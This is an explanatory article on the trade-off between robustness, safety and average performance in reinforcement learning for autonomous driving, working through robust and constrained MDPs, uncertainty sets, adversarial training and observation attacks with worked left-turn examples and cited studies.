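# Robustness and average performance in safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

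## What do robustness, safety and performance mean for a car that learns to drive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward it receives after each action. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it widely to automated driving, especially to motion planning, which determines when a car brakes, merges or turns. A driving rule learned this way can do well in the traffic it trained in but badly in other conditions, such as when a sensor misreads a distance or an oncoming driver speeds up instead of giving way. Engineers can protect a car against such conditions in several ways, but the protected car often drives more slowly or completes fewer trips in ordinary traffic. The central practical question in safe and robust reinforcement learning for driving is how large this loss is and when designers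 can avoid it.

### One left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) simulates this manoeuvre in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and its set-up illustrates all the basic concepts.

The state is the complete situation at one moment, including every vehicle's position and speed. No car has access to all of that. What its sensors deliver is the observation, which here consists of the car's own speed and heading, plus the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The action is a single number, an acceleration between −7.6 and +7.6 metres per second squared. A policy, written π, is the learned rule that turns observations into actions; in current work it is usually a neural network. After each action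 the simulator computes the next state and a reward:

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - c$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is the top speed of 15 metres per second, and $c$ is 1 if the car has collided and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Fan and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and capped each episode at 30 steps, so a reward at the end still counts for about three quarters of its undiscounted value. They trained their policies for 3,000 episodes.

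This reward sets the relative weight of speed and safety. A crash subtracts 1, the same amount the car gains in a single step at top speed, and the car may also lose the rewards it would have collected afterwards. Other designers choose different weights and add other terms. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, list the usual terms as task completion, safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, which most studies combine in a weighted sum. They warn that a poorly chosen combination can leave the car stuck in unintended behaviour, such as following other vehicles slowly forever.

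### Three objectives

States, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process. The transition probabilities, written P, give the chance of each next state after each action. They cover how the car responds to its brakes and also what the other drivers do. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

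$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all random outcomes. A policy that sometimes crashes can therefore still score highest, if its rewards on other runs are large enough to offset the crashes.

One remedy is to take safety out of the reward and give it a budget of its own. In a constrained Markov decision process each step carries a safety cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and the policy has to keep the expected total cost below a limit $d$:

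$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describes it as the prevalent formalism in the field. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, $J_c$ is essentially the probability of crashing, and a limit of 0.01 tolerates about one crash in every hundred turns. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the constraint bounds the average over many episodes and does not rule out any individual violation. A designer can instead require a minimum distance to other vehicles at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this kind of requirement is hard to meet through learning alone, so engineers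 tend to enforce it with a separate mechanism outside the policy.

Both of these objectives take the transition probabilities as given. In practice someone has to estimate them from a finite record of traffic, or build them into a simulator, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a policy which performs well for the estimate may not perform well for probabilities close by. Suppose the records suggest that oncoming drivers give way six times in ten. The true figure might be five or seven, and a policy tuned to six could accept gaps that are too small. The robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every plausible P, and looks for the policy whose worst return over that set is highest:

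$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi, P)$$

Mathematicians often describe this as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the least favourable P in the set. Grand-Clément's notes concern transition probabilities, but driving researchers use the same scheme for sensor errors, where the adversary alters the observation by up to a fixed amount ε. In both versions the designer chooses how wide the set is, and the guarantee holds only within it.

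Nominal conditions are those the designer expects and usually trains in, and nominal performance is a policy's average performance in them. Worst-case performance is its performance under the least favourable conditions in its uncertainty set. The price of robustness is the nominal performance that a designer gives up to improve worst-case performance.

A policy can meet one of these objectives and fail another badly. The methods Fan and colleagues tested on the left turn included SAC_Lag, a standard learning algorithm with an added safety constraint. They then used a second trained network to distort SAC_Lag's observations, changing each entry by at most ε.

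| Size of distortion (ε) | Success rate | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 13.12 |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 1.4% | 13.11 |
| 0.03 | 16.75% | 83.25% | 13.56 |
| 0.05 | 4.83% | 92.33% | 12.33 |

With clean sensing, the constrained policy had no collisions and was the fastest of the seven policies compared. At the largest distortion, it crashed in more than nine out of ten episodes. It had learned to keep expected cost low under accurate observations, and its training had not prepared it for false ones. The distortions came from a deliberate attacker that plans several steps ahead. Random sensor noise is a milder test, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have no severe consequences.

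A robust policy may also be unsafe. The robust objective maximises the worst-case return but does not include the limit $d$. Return depends on both speed and crashes, so the policy with the best worst case may still crash more often than a regulator would accept.

### Measuring a drive

Return is hard to compare between studies because each defines its own reward, so researchers report more tangible measures. Success rate is the share of test episodes in which the car reaches its goal without a crash, and collision rate is the share that end in a crash. The two don't have to add up to 100%. At a distortion of 0.03, a policy that Fan and colleagues trained with the TD3 algorithm succeeded in about 3% of episodes, crashed in about 45%, and did neither in the remaining half.

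Average speed is the usual measure of efficiency, but it can mislead on its own. Another of their policies, trained with the algorithm PPO, averaged 13.05 metres per second with clean observations and 13.67 under the strongest attack, even though it crashed in 99% of its episodes under that attack.

A simple yes or no for success leaves out too much detail on longer drives, so researchers also record route completion, the percentage of the planned distance that the car covers. The public leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, multiplies this percentage by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the factor as 1 divided by (1 + the weighted number of infractions), where hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.7 and running a red light 0.4. A car that finishes its route and whose only infraction is hitting one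 vehicle scores 100/1.7, or about 59 out of 100. The leaderboard also ends the run of a car that takes no action for 180 simulated seconds or takes too long to finish the route, and it penalises a car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it.

Those rules exist because a parked car, judged on collisions alone, scores better than every policy that makes the turn. It never drives into anything, and it satisfies any safety limit $d$, however strict. It also looks robust, because oncoming drivers can hardly affect a car that never enters the junction.

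Learning algorithms readily settle on keeping the car still. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows that under one published driving reward, an idle car earns a return of exactly 0, because it gains nothing for distance and loses nothing for collisions or leaving the lane. If an untrained policy's attempts mostly end in crashes that score below 0, staying still scores better. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found that its simulated drivers would settle on braking to a standstill to prevent collisions, and added a minimum speed to the reward to stop this. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains driving policies in traffic made up of copies of themselves, recommends including enough positive reward alongside the collision penalties, especially early in training.

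Milder forms of the same failure occur in finished systems. In *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), one learned policy ran out of time in tests with at most two other vehicles. Planners without reinforcement learning have the problem too. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares several of them on a left turn across dense traffic. One deadlocked with the oncoming cars, and another waited when it could have gone. The paper's proposed planner had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs.

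Until 2025, the CARLA leaderboard's penalty for infractions compounded, and CARLA reports that teams learned to exploit this by stopping partway along a route, which scored higher than trying to finish it. If infractions come at a steady rate, a compounding penalty can make the score peak well before the destination, whereas the formula used since March 2025 makes the score rise with every further kilometre.

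Driving slowly does not guarantee safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that is not a reinforcement-learning policy, in 273 simulated runs of an unprotected left turn. They rated its approach to the conflict as ultra-conservative, the most cautious of five grades, in about two thirds of the runs, but it still crashed in seven. We can therefore learn very little about a driving policy from its collision rate or its speed alone, and a useful study reports both collisions and progress from the same test episodes.

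### Five kinds of unpredictable conditions

"Robust" means little until one adds what the policy is robust to. For driving, the conditions that designers worry about fall into five kinds.

- Wrong observations. Noise, a fault or an attack makes an oncoming car appear farther away or slower than it is. The distortions in Fan and colleagues' tests belong here.
- Changed vehicle dynamics. On a wet road or with a full load the car brakes and accelerates less sharply than it did in training, and a gap that used to be long enough no longer is.
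- Unusual behaviour by others. Autoware.Universe hit nobody in Liu and colleagues' simulated tests with pedestrians at a crosswalk. When the pedestrians crossed where there was no crosswalk, it collided in 79% of runs.
- Unfamiliar roads or traffic. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tests learned policies on three intersections that were absent from training. As the traffic density setting doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, the success rate of the policy with the paper's complete reward fell from 73.1% to 48.4%, and its collision rate rose from 19.6% to 38.8%.
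- Late or missing messages. Cars can send each other direct wireless messages, known as V2V communication, and so learn of a vehicle hidden behind a truck. Li and colleagues describe such information as a way to extend observation beyond the range of the car's own sensors. A policy that has come to depend on it may be in trouble when the message arrives a second late.

In a Markov decision process, these five fall into two kinds. Most studies train one car and treat all other road users as part of its environment, so a slippery road, an erratic driver and a strange junction all change the transition probabilities. Bad sensors and lost messages corrupt the car's observations without changing the traffic. Protecting the car against one of the five doesn't guarantee protection against the others.

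### Four kinds of protection, and where the evidence comes from

Robust training exposes the policy to unfavourable conditions from an uncertainty set as it learns. Often a second learner produces these conditions, which is called adversarial training. Constraints keep the expected safety cost below a limit while the policy learns to maximise its reward. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action while the car is driving and replaces or corrects the unsafe ones. Coordination means that vehicles learn jointly, share information or allow for each other's reactions, often through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners share one environment.

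Nearly all measurements of these methods come from simulators. *Integrating Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-based Path Planners for Automated Driving* (2020) explains why: a learner has to fail many times before it succeeds, and those failures would be unacceptable on public roads. But simulators are less realistic, especially in how other drivers behave. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, observe that popular simulators such as SUMO and CARLA typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories, and that such rules poorly reproduce how much real drivers vary and adapt.

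Careful calibration can narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues tuned their simulated traffic until it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They still took two real cars to a test track, because vehicle dynamics and other physical effects are often hard to replicate in software. Most reinforcement-learning studies have no such check. In Fan and colleagues' left-turn task, the oncoming cars all follow one standard SUMO lane-changing model, so the 100% success rate with clean sensing was measured only against that model.

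## Why does guarding against the worst case lower the average?

Policies that score well in ordinary traffic usually take small risks, because most of the time these save a few seconds and cause no harm. A robust policy gives up those savings wherever the same risk would outweigh them under the worst conditions in its uncertainty set. A left turn with only two options shows the arithmetic.

### A left turn in numbers

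The figures in this example are invented. Completing the turn is worth 10 points, each second of waiting costs 1 point, and a crash costs 1,000. The car can turn early, after 2 seconds, and crash with probability q. Or it can hold back for 6 seconds until the road is clear, with no risk of a crash. The expected scores are:

$$\text{early: } 10 - 2 - 1000q = 8 - 1000q \qquad\qquad \text{hold: } 10 - 6 = 4$$

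The designer's best estimate of q is 0.001, but oncoming drivers might be more aggressive than the records suggest, so the uncertainty set includes values up to 0.01.

| | Nominal (q = 0.001) | Worst case (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn early | 7 | −2 |
| Hold back | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the score in the first column, so it turns early. Robust reinforcement learning compares the lowest score of each option, −2 for turning early and 4 for holding back, so it holds back. That choice raises the worst-case score by 6 points and lowers the nominal score by 3.

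The price can never be negative. If $\pi_N$ is the best policy for the estimated transition probabilities $\hat{P}$, and $\pi_R$ is the best policy for the worst case, then

$$J(\pi_N, \hat{P}) - J(\pi_R, \hat{P}) \ge 0$$

because $\pi_N$ is by definition the policy that scores highest under $\hat{P}$.

How much the average score falls depends on how far the uncertainty set extends. Turning early and holding back score the same when 8 − 1000q = 4, which is at q = 0.004. If the set stops short of that value, the robust choice is still to turn early, and the average score doesn't fall. Once the set extends past 0.004, the robust choice is to hold back, and the average score falls by 3. Widening the set further doesn't increase this loss, because holding back leaves no risk to remove. A real drive contains many such decisions with different thresholds. Widening the set changes these decisions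 one after another, so the loss tends to grow in smaller steps.

A designer can compromise between the two objectives by giving the nominal score a weight λ and the worst case a weight 1 − λ. Turning early then scores 7λ − 2(1 − λ), or 9λ − 2, and holding back scores 4 whatever the weight. The two are equal at λ = 2/3. The weight can be read as a belief about how often traffic conditions are nominal. If the crash probability q is 0.001 on two thirds of turns and 0.01 on the rest, it averages 0.004, which is the same switching point as before. Holding back is therefore better on average only if the bad conditions occur on more than a third of turns. The robust objective does not depend on how often they occur. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi, 2017) notes that hedging against an unlikely worst case may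 lead to losses in other situations.

### The frontier between average and worst case

The car can also mix its two options by turning early on a random share x of its turns. Its nominal score is then 4 + 3x and its worst-case score is 4 − 6x, so raising the nominal score by one point lowers the worst-case score by two. These mixtures form a Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which neither score can rise without the other falling.

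Driving policies make long chains of decisions, which makes their frontier harder to find. An early explicit treatment dates from 2006, when Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed maximising a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \lambda \, J_{\text{nominal}}(\pi) + (1 - \lambda) \, J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and a weight of 0 gives the purely robust version. Xu and Mannor proved that when only the rewards are uncertain, solving this problem for all weights finds every policy on the frontier. A designer can then look at the whole frontier before choosing a compromise.

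The proof depends on the shape of the frontier. Maximising a weighted sum finds only the points that a straight line can touch from outside, so it would miss any point inside a dent. There are no dents when the transition probabilities are known. Each policy then corresponds to a list of how often, on average, the car visits each state and takes each action there, and any mixture of two such lists is the list of some third policy. Nominal return is a linear function of the list. Worst-case return is the lowest of many linear functions, one for each possible set of rewards, so a mixture's worst-case return is at least the weighted average of the two original policies' worst-case returns. The frontier must therefore be straight or bulge outwards.

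In Xu and Mannor's numerical example, an operator decides at each stage whether to replace a machine at a known cost or keep running it. Both the running cost and the uncertainty about it grow as the machine wears out. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has a cost of 16.79 in expected conditions and 29.28 in the worst case, while the most robust policy has costs of 18.76 and 25.68. Switching from the first to the second raises the cost by about 12% in expected conditions and lowers it by about 12% in the worst case. They also tested each policy on 300 random draws of the running costs. Policies close to the lowest-nominal-cost policy did well on mean cost but worse on measures that penalise large costs heavily.

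Driving seldom fits this case. The designer writes the reward and knows it exactly, but is uncertain about the transition probabilities, which describe how the traffic will move. The best compromise may then depend on how the car reached its current state as well as on the state itself.

Xu and Mannor use a small network of states to show that the best action in a state can depend on how it was reached. A coin flip sends a traveller down road A or road B. Under the nominal model, road A leads to a reward of 10, and only in the worst case does it lead to a certain junction. Road B always leads to that junction. A safe option there gives a reward of 5, and a risky option gives 8 nominally and 4 at worst. If the nominal and worst-case rewards have equal weight, the risky option is better for a traveller from road B, because it totals 8 + 4 = 12 and the safe one totals 5 + 5 = 10. A traveller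 from road A reaches the junction only in the worst case, so the safe option is better, because it gives 5 rather than 4. A policy without memory can't choose the best action for both travellers.

Memory can also help a policy work out which model is true. In an example from Grand-Clément, there are two models and two actions. Action 1 earns 1 point in the first model, and action 2 earns 4 points in the second. Either success ends the task, and the other action in each model does nothing. Each step of delay halves the reward. A policy that always takes action 1 earns 1 point in the first model and 0 in the second. A policy that tries action 1 once and then switches to action 2 still earns 1 point in the first model, and it earns 2 in the second.

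But there are far more policies with memory, which makes the search much harder. Grand-Clément notes that even with two models and equal weights, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. It is more practical to fix one uncertainty set and look for a single policy that does well against it, often through adversarial training, which only approximates the worst case. The choice of set then largely determines how much average performance is lost.

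### How the uncertainty set adds caution

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why robust policies are often more cautious than necessary. Designers find it hard to construct a suitable set of environment models to guard against, and may make it too large. The usual methods also assume that every state can be at its worst independently of the others.

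The effect of size has a simple formula for one common kind of set, which contains every transition model within a fixed distance β of the estimate. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use the result that taking the worst case over such a set is the same as subtracting a penalty at each step:

$$\text{robust value} = \text{nominal value} - \gamma \, \beta \, \kappa(v)$$

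Here κ(v) measures how far apart the values of different states are. The penalty grows with the size of the set and with the difference between good and bad outcomes. This difference is very large in driving, because a crash is much worse than a delay. In the invented left turn, a crash loses 1,000 points and the set includes crash probabilities up to 0.009 above the estimate, so the penalty lowers the value of turning early by 9 points, from 7 to −2. Sets of this shape are convenient to compute with, but Kumar and colleagues concede that they may include absurd models and lead to needlessly conservative policies.

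In an extreme case from Derman and colleagues' experiments, a simulated Mars rover has to cross a 10-by-10 grid within 200 steps. Each time it moves towards the goal, it fails with probability p. They trained it at p = 0.005, but the robust version also had to guard against 15 values of p drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1. In 100 test runs at p = 0.005, the robust rover never reached the goal. It had learned to avoid moving towards it, much as a car can avoid crashing by staying parked. A route with 15 moves towards the goal succeeds about 93% of the time at p = 0.005, but only about once in 33,000 attempts at p = 0.5, so staying away from the goal is the best policy against a set that includes such values.

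One remedy is to re-centre the set on updated estimates as observations come in. Derman and colleagues' method does this and adds a bonus for actions whose value is still uncertain. They tested it on a small task in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.14 and risky ones give either 1 or 0. The chance of the higher reward changed during the run, from 0.001 to 0.8, then 0.1, then 0.9. A robust policy with a fixed set chose the safe action throughout, even when the risky actions averaged 0.8 or 0.9. For the rover they used a simplified version that keeps the set fixed and relies on the bonus alone. It reached the goal regularly at p = 0.005 and still reached it at p = 0.2. The excess caution in the rover test therefore came partly from too little exploration, not only from the large set. Messages from other vehicles can also shrink the set by ruling out some of the things an oncoming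 driver might do.

The assumption of independent worst cases, which researchers call rectangularity, makes the calculation manageable. Without any such structure, computing the worst case of even a single fixed policy is NP-hard, and according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) so is approximating it. If the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately in each state s, the problem breaks up into one small problem per state:

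$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a) \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma \, v(s') \right]$$

An algorithm can solve this equation by starting from a guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values stop changing. But the set now contains combinations that could never occur. Derman and colleagues compare this to a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position, including positions that can't arise in the same game.

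The left turn shows how much this can lower the nominal score. Suppose a route has two such turns, and rush-hour traffic raises the crash probability of an early turn from 0.001 to 0.006. The rush flows one way in the morning and the other way in the evening, so it affects one junction or the other but never both on the same trip, and the car doesn't know the time of day. Turning early at both junctions scores at least 2 + 7 = 9. Holding back at both scores 8, and turning early at only one scores 6 at worst, so the robust choice is to turn early twice. An uncertainty set that treats the junctions as independent also contains an impossible trip with rush-hour traffic at both. Including that trip lowers the worst case of turning early twice to 4, so the robust choice becomes holding back twice, and the nominal score drops by 6 points, from 14 to 8.

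*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that in many applications the transition probabilities are linked by shared underlying factors. Rain, for instance, lengthens braking distances at every junction at once. A numerical example in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) illustrates the effect of such links. A policy optimised for nominal conditions had a worst-case score of 85.46 against a set with independent states, but 90.04 against a set in which shared factors linked them. Optimising for the worst case raised the first score only to 86.62 and left the second unchanged, because the nominal policy was already as robust as any other against the linked set.

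Some ambiguity sets also let the adversary choose separately for every action in every state. Kumar and colleagues note that this leads to even more conservative strategies. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that the milder assumption of independence only between states typically gives better policies, for example when the set is built from data.

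Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019) tried narrower sets on a driving task in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*. Their simulated car approaches a busy roundabout and earns reward for driving fast along its route without colliding. In the first test, it doesn't know which exits the other drivers will take, so the set contains one complete model for each possibility. The planner simulates a whole sequence of actions under every model before taking the lowest total reward, so a simulated driver can't switch exits halfway through. In the second test, the car knows the other drivers' routes but not their driving styles. The planner predicts a range of possible positions at each moment and assumes the worst position in each range. This is quicker but more pessimistic, because the worst positions at different moments may belong to different driving styles.

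| What the car does not know | Planner | Worst-case return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Uses the true model | 9.83 | 10.84 |
| Other drivers' exits | Trusts one model from the set | 2.09 | 8.85 |
| Other drivers' exits | Robust | 8.99 | 10.78 |
| Other drivers' styles | Trusts one model from the set | 1.99 | 9.95 |
| Other drivers' styles | Robust | 7.88 | 10.73 |

Over 100 episodes, the robust planners had higher average and worst-case returns than a planner that picked one model at random from the set and trusted it. This is weaker evidence for robustness than it looks, because the other planner was often wrong about the traffic. A fairer comparison would be with a planner that maximises the average return over all the models, but Leurent and colleagues did not test one. Such a planner could hardly do better than one that knows the true model, which averaged 10.84. The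 robust planners came within 0.06 and 0.11 points of that, so robustness probably lowered their average return by about 1% or less. Their sets contained only plausible behaviour by other drivers, whereas the rover had to prepare for near-certain failure at every step.

### Extra data is a separate cost

Robust training may also need more data than ordinary training. Designers collect this extra data from simulation or recorded traffic before the car drives, and the amount they need is a weak predictor of how many trips the finished policy will complete.

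*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many sampled transitions a learner needs to come within ε of the best possible policy. It measures the size σ of the uncertainty set by total variation distance and by chi-squared divergence. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Chi-squared divergence squares the relative change in each probability, so it rises sharply when a rare event becomes more common. In the left turn, raising the crash probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a total variation distance of 0.009 and a chi-squared divergence of about 0.08.

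With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the required numbers of samples are:

$$N_{\text{ordinary}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2} \qquad N_{\text{TV}} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma,\, \sigma\}\, \varepsilon^2} \qquad N_{\chi^2} \sim \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2} \;\; (\sigma \approx 1)$$

When the uncertainty set is defined by total variation, robust learning never needs more data than ordinary learning. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, as in Fan and colleagues' left-turn study, and an uncertainty set of size σ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as much. Under chi-squared divergence, with the same γ and σ near 1, it needs about 100 times as much data as ordinary learning.

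Robust learning under total variation needs fewer samples than standard learning, even though the robust problem seems harder. In the supplement to the journal version, Shi et al. attribute this to a smaller gap between the values of the best and worst states. From any state, the adversary can shift a share σ of the probability to the worst outcome, which pulls the robust values of all states closer together. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a σ of 0.1 reduces the largest possible gap from about 100 to about 10. Estimation errors then have less effect. Under chi-squared divergence, the worst case depends on the variance of the outcomes, which is hard to estimate when bad outcomes are rare. This may partly explain why robust learning needs more samples under that divergence.

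These results hold for a finite number of states and a simulator that can start from any of them, so they don't carry over directly to neural networks that drive on continuous sensor readings. They do show that the amount of data needed for training and the loss in average performance can move in opposite directions. A policy trained against a large total-variation set may need little data and still drive far too cautiously. A designer with unlimited data would still lose 3 points on the invented left turn if the set had to reach 0.01. More data reduces that loss only if the set was wide because there were few records, and doesn't help if drivers really do vary that much.

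### When robustness costs nothing

Guarding against the worst case does not lower the average if the same policy is best in both nominal conditions and the worst case, as on the left turn when q cannot exceed 0.004. The loss can also be smaller than it first appears, because several policies may tie in the worst case but differ everywhere else. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, one always twice as likely as the other to lead to a reward. The uncertainty set includes the possibility that both probabilities are zero. In that worst case no policy earns any reward, so every policy counts as optimally robust, including one that always takes the inferior action.

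A standard robust algorithm might return any of these policies. Abate and colleagues add a second requirement, that no other policy does at least as well throughout the set and better somewhere in it. They prove that a policy meeting both requirements always exists if the states are independent, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than the standard method. This matters for driving whenever the set includes conditions in which nothing the car does will help. For example, if a blocked exit can make the turn impossible, so that every policy scores the same, a parked car is as robust as a good driver by the usual definition. Only the second requirement distinguishes them.

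Robust policies sometimes outperform ordinary ones in experiments, even under nominal conditions. By the inequality for the price of robustness, no robust policy can beat a true nominal optimum, so unless the difference is due to chance, the ordinary learner must have failed to reach that optimum. Derman and colleagues saw such a result on Cartpole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole. They trained four learners with a pole length of 0.75. At that length, their robust method with the exploration bonus scored best, ahead of two non-robust methods, while the robust method without the bonus was too conservative and visited a much narrower range of positions. The bonus probably helped the learner find a better policy, which improved performance by more than any loss from robustness.

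## What does training against an adversary cost in ordinary traffic?

An uncertainty set for real traffic contains too many conditions to test each one, so adversarial training uses a second learner, the adversary, to search for harmful ones. Ordinary simulation produces too few of these cases. If an early left turn ends in a crash once in a thousand attempts, as in the invented example, 3,000 training episodes contain about three crashes. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, note that when failures are so rare, even a large penalty may hardly change the average.

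The policy and the adversary usually take turns training. The policy trains for a few updates while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary trains against the fixed policy, and the cycle repeats. Ma and colleagues ran 4,000 of these cycles in their experiment. The adversary may disturb the car's steering and acceleration, distort its observations or control another vehicle, within limits the designer sets. After training, the adversary is removed, but the policy keeps the responses it learned. It may brake for dangers that no longer occur, or drive badly in normal conditions because it trained too little in them.

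### Choosing the adversary's reward

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the exact negative of the car's, so whatever the car loses the adversary gains. This matches the max-min objective of robust reinforcement learning, with the adversary in the role of Nature. In a general-sum game the two rewards need not cancel out, and the adversary can have an aim of its own, such as causing collisions:

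$$r_{\text{adv}} = -r \;\; \text{(zero-sum)} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{adv}} = c \;\; \text{(general-sum, collisions only)}$$

Fan and colleagues argue that zero-sum rewards suit driving poorly, because the car's reward covers speed and comfort as well as safety. Under their left-turn reward, v/15 − c, slowing the car by 7.5 metres per second for two steps lowers its reward by 1 point, the same as the penalty for a crash. A zero-sum adversary can therefore do well by slowing the car, which gives the policy less practice at avoiding collisions. For this reason, Fan and colleagues reward their adversary only for collisions.

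*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes the opposite case. An adversary that targets only collisions overlooks other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction, and it often becomes so aggressive that the policy can't learn from it. Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different dangers. Finding out which danger matters more would require changing only the adversary's reward, and Ma and colleagues did something close to this.

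### An early comparison on an empty road

Ma and colleagues' simulated car drives on a straight three-lane road with no other vehicles. It starts in the centre lane at 10 metres per second and has up to 10 seconds to settle into a randomly assigned lane. It earns reward for speed, smooth control and staying close to the middle of the target lane. Leaving the road ends the run and counts as a collision. The adversary disturbs acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values.

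They trained five policies. The baseline learned without disturbances. Two learned by the alternating scheme described above, and two by fictitious self-play, in which each learner trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour and not just the latest version. In each pair, one adversary had a zero-sum reward and the other had a semi-competitive one, which adds a bonus $r_c$ whenever a disturbance stays below the maximum size:

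$$r_{\text{adv}} = -r + r_c$$

Early in training, even weak disturbances make the car fail, so the adversary can cause failures and still earn the bonus. As the policy improves, weak disturbances cause fewer failures, and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to cause them. The difficulty therefore rises roughly in step with the car's ability.

Ma and colleagues saw three failures under zero-sum rewards. Some policies became too conservative and performed poorly. Others failed early in training and never recovered. In the third case, the adversary always applied the maximum disturbance, so the policy adapted to that pattern and handled others poorly.

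Each policy ran 500 times per test. Efficiency was measured by average reward without the collision penalty, and safety by the share of runs that left the road. Some tests used random disturbances or a newly trained adversary. Others changed the vehicle from the one used in training, either by limiting its steering to a turn of at most 4.5 degrees per time step or by moving its axles closer together or farther apart.

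Most of the robust policies did worse than the baseline on both safety and efficiency. The exception was the policy trained by fictitious self-play with the semi-competitive reward, which never left the road under random disturbances or against the new adversary. When the vehicle changed, it was safer than the baseline and earned only slightly less reward.

A policy that loses both safety and efficiency gets nothing in return, so its losses are not the usual trade-off for robustness. Ma and colleagues suspect that the learners settled into poor equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Differences in training may also have contributed, because Ma and colleagues matched the methods by computing time and, by their settings, the baseline's later training used about five times as much simulated driving as policies got under the alternating scheme.

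The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary traffic. There were no other cars to delay, and every test included some disturbance, so none measured nominal performance directly. But the experiment does show that training with a robust method can itself fail, regardless of the theoretical trade-off between robustness and average performance.

### When the adversary distorts what the car observes

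False observations raise a difficulty that disturbed controls do not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe it with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy π satisfies

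$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s') \right]$$

The policy chooses its action from the false state ŝ, but the world moves on from the true state s.

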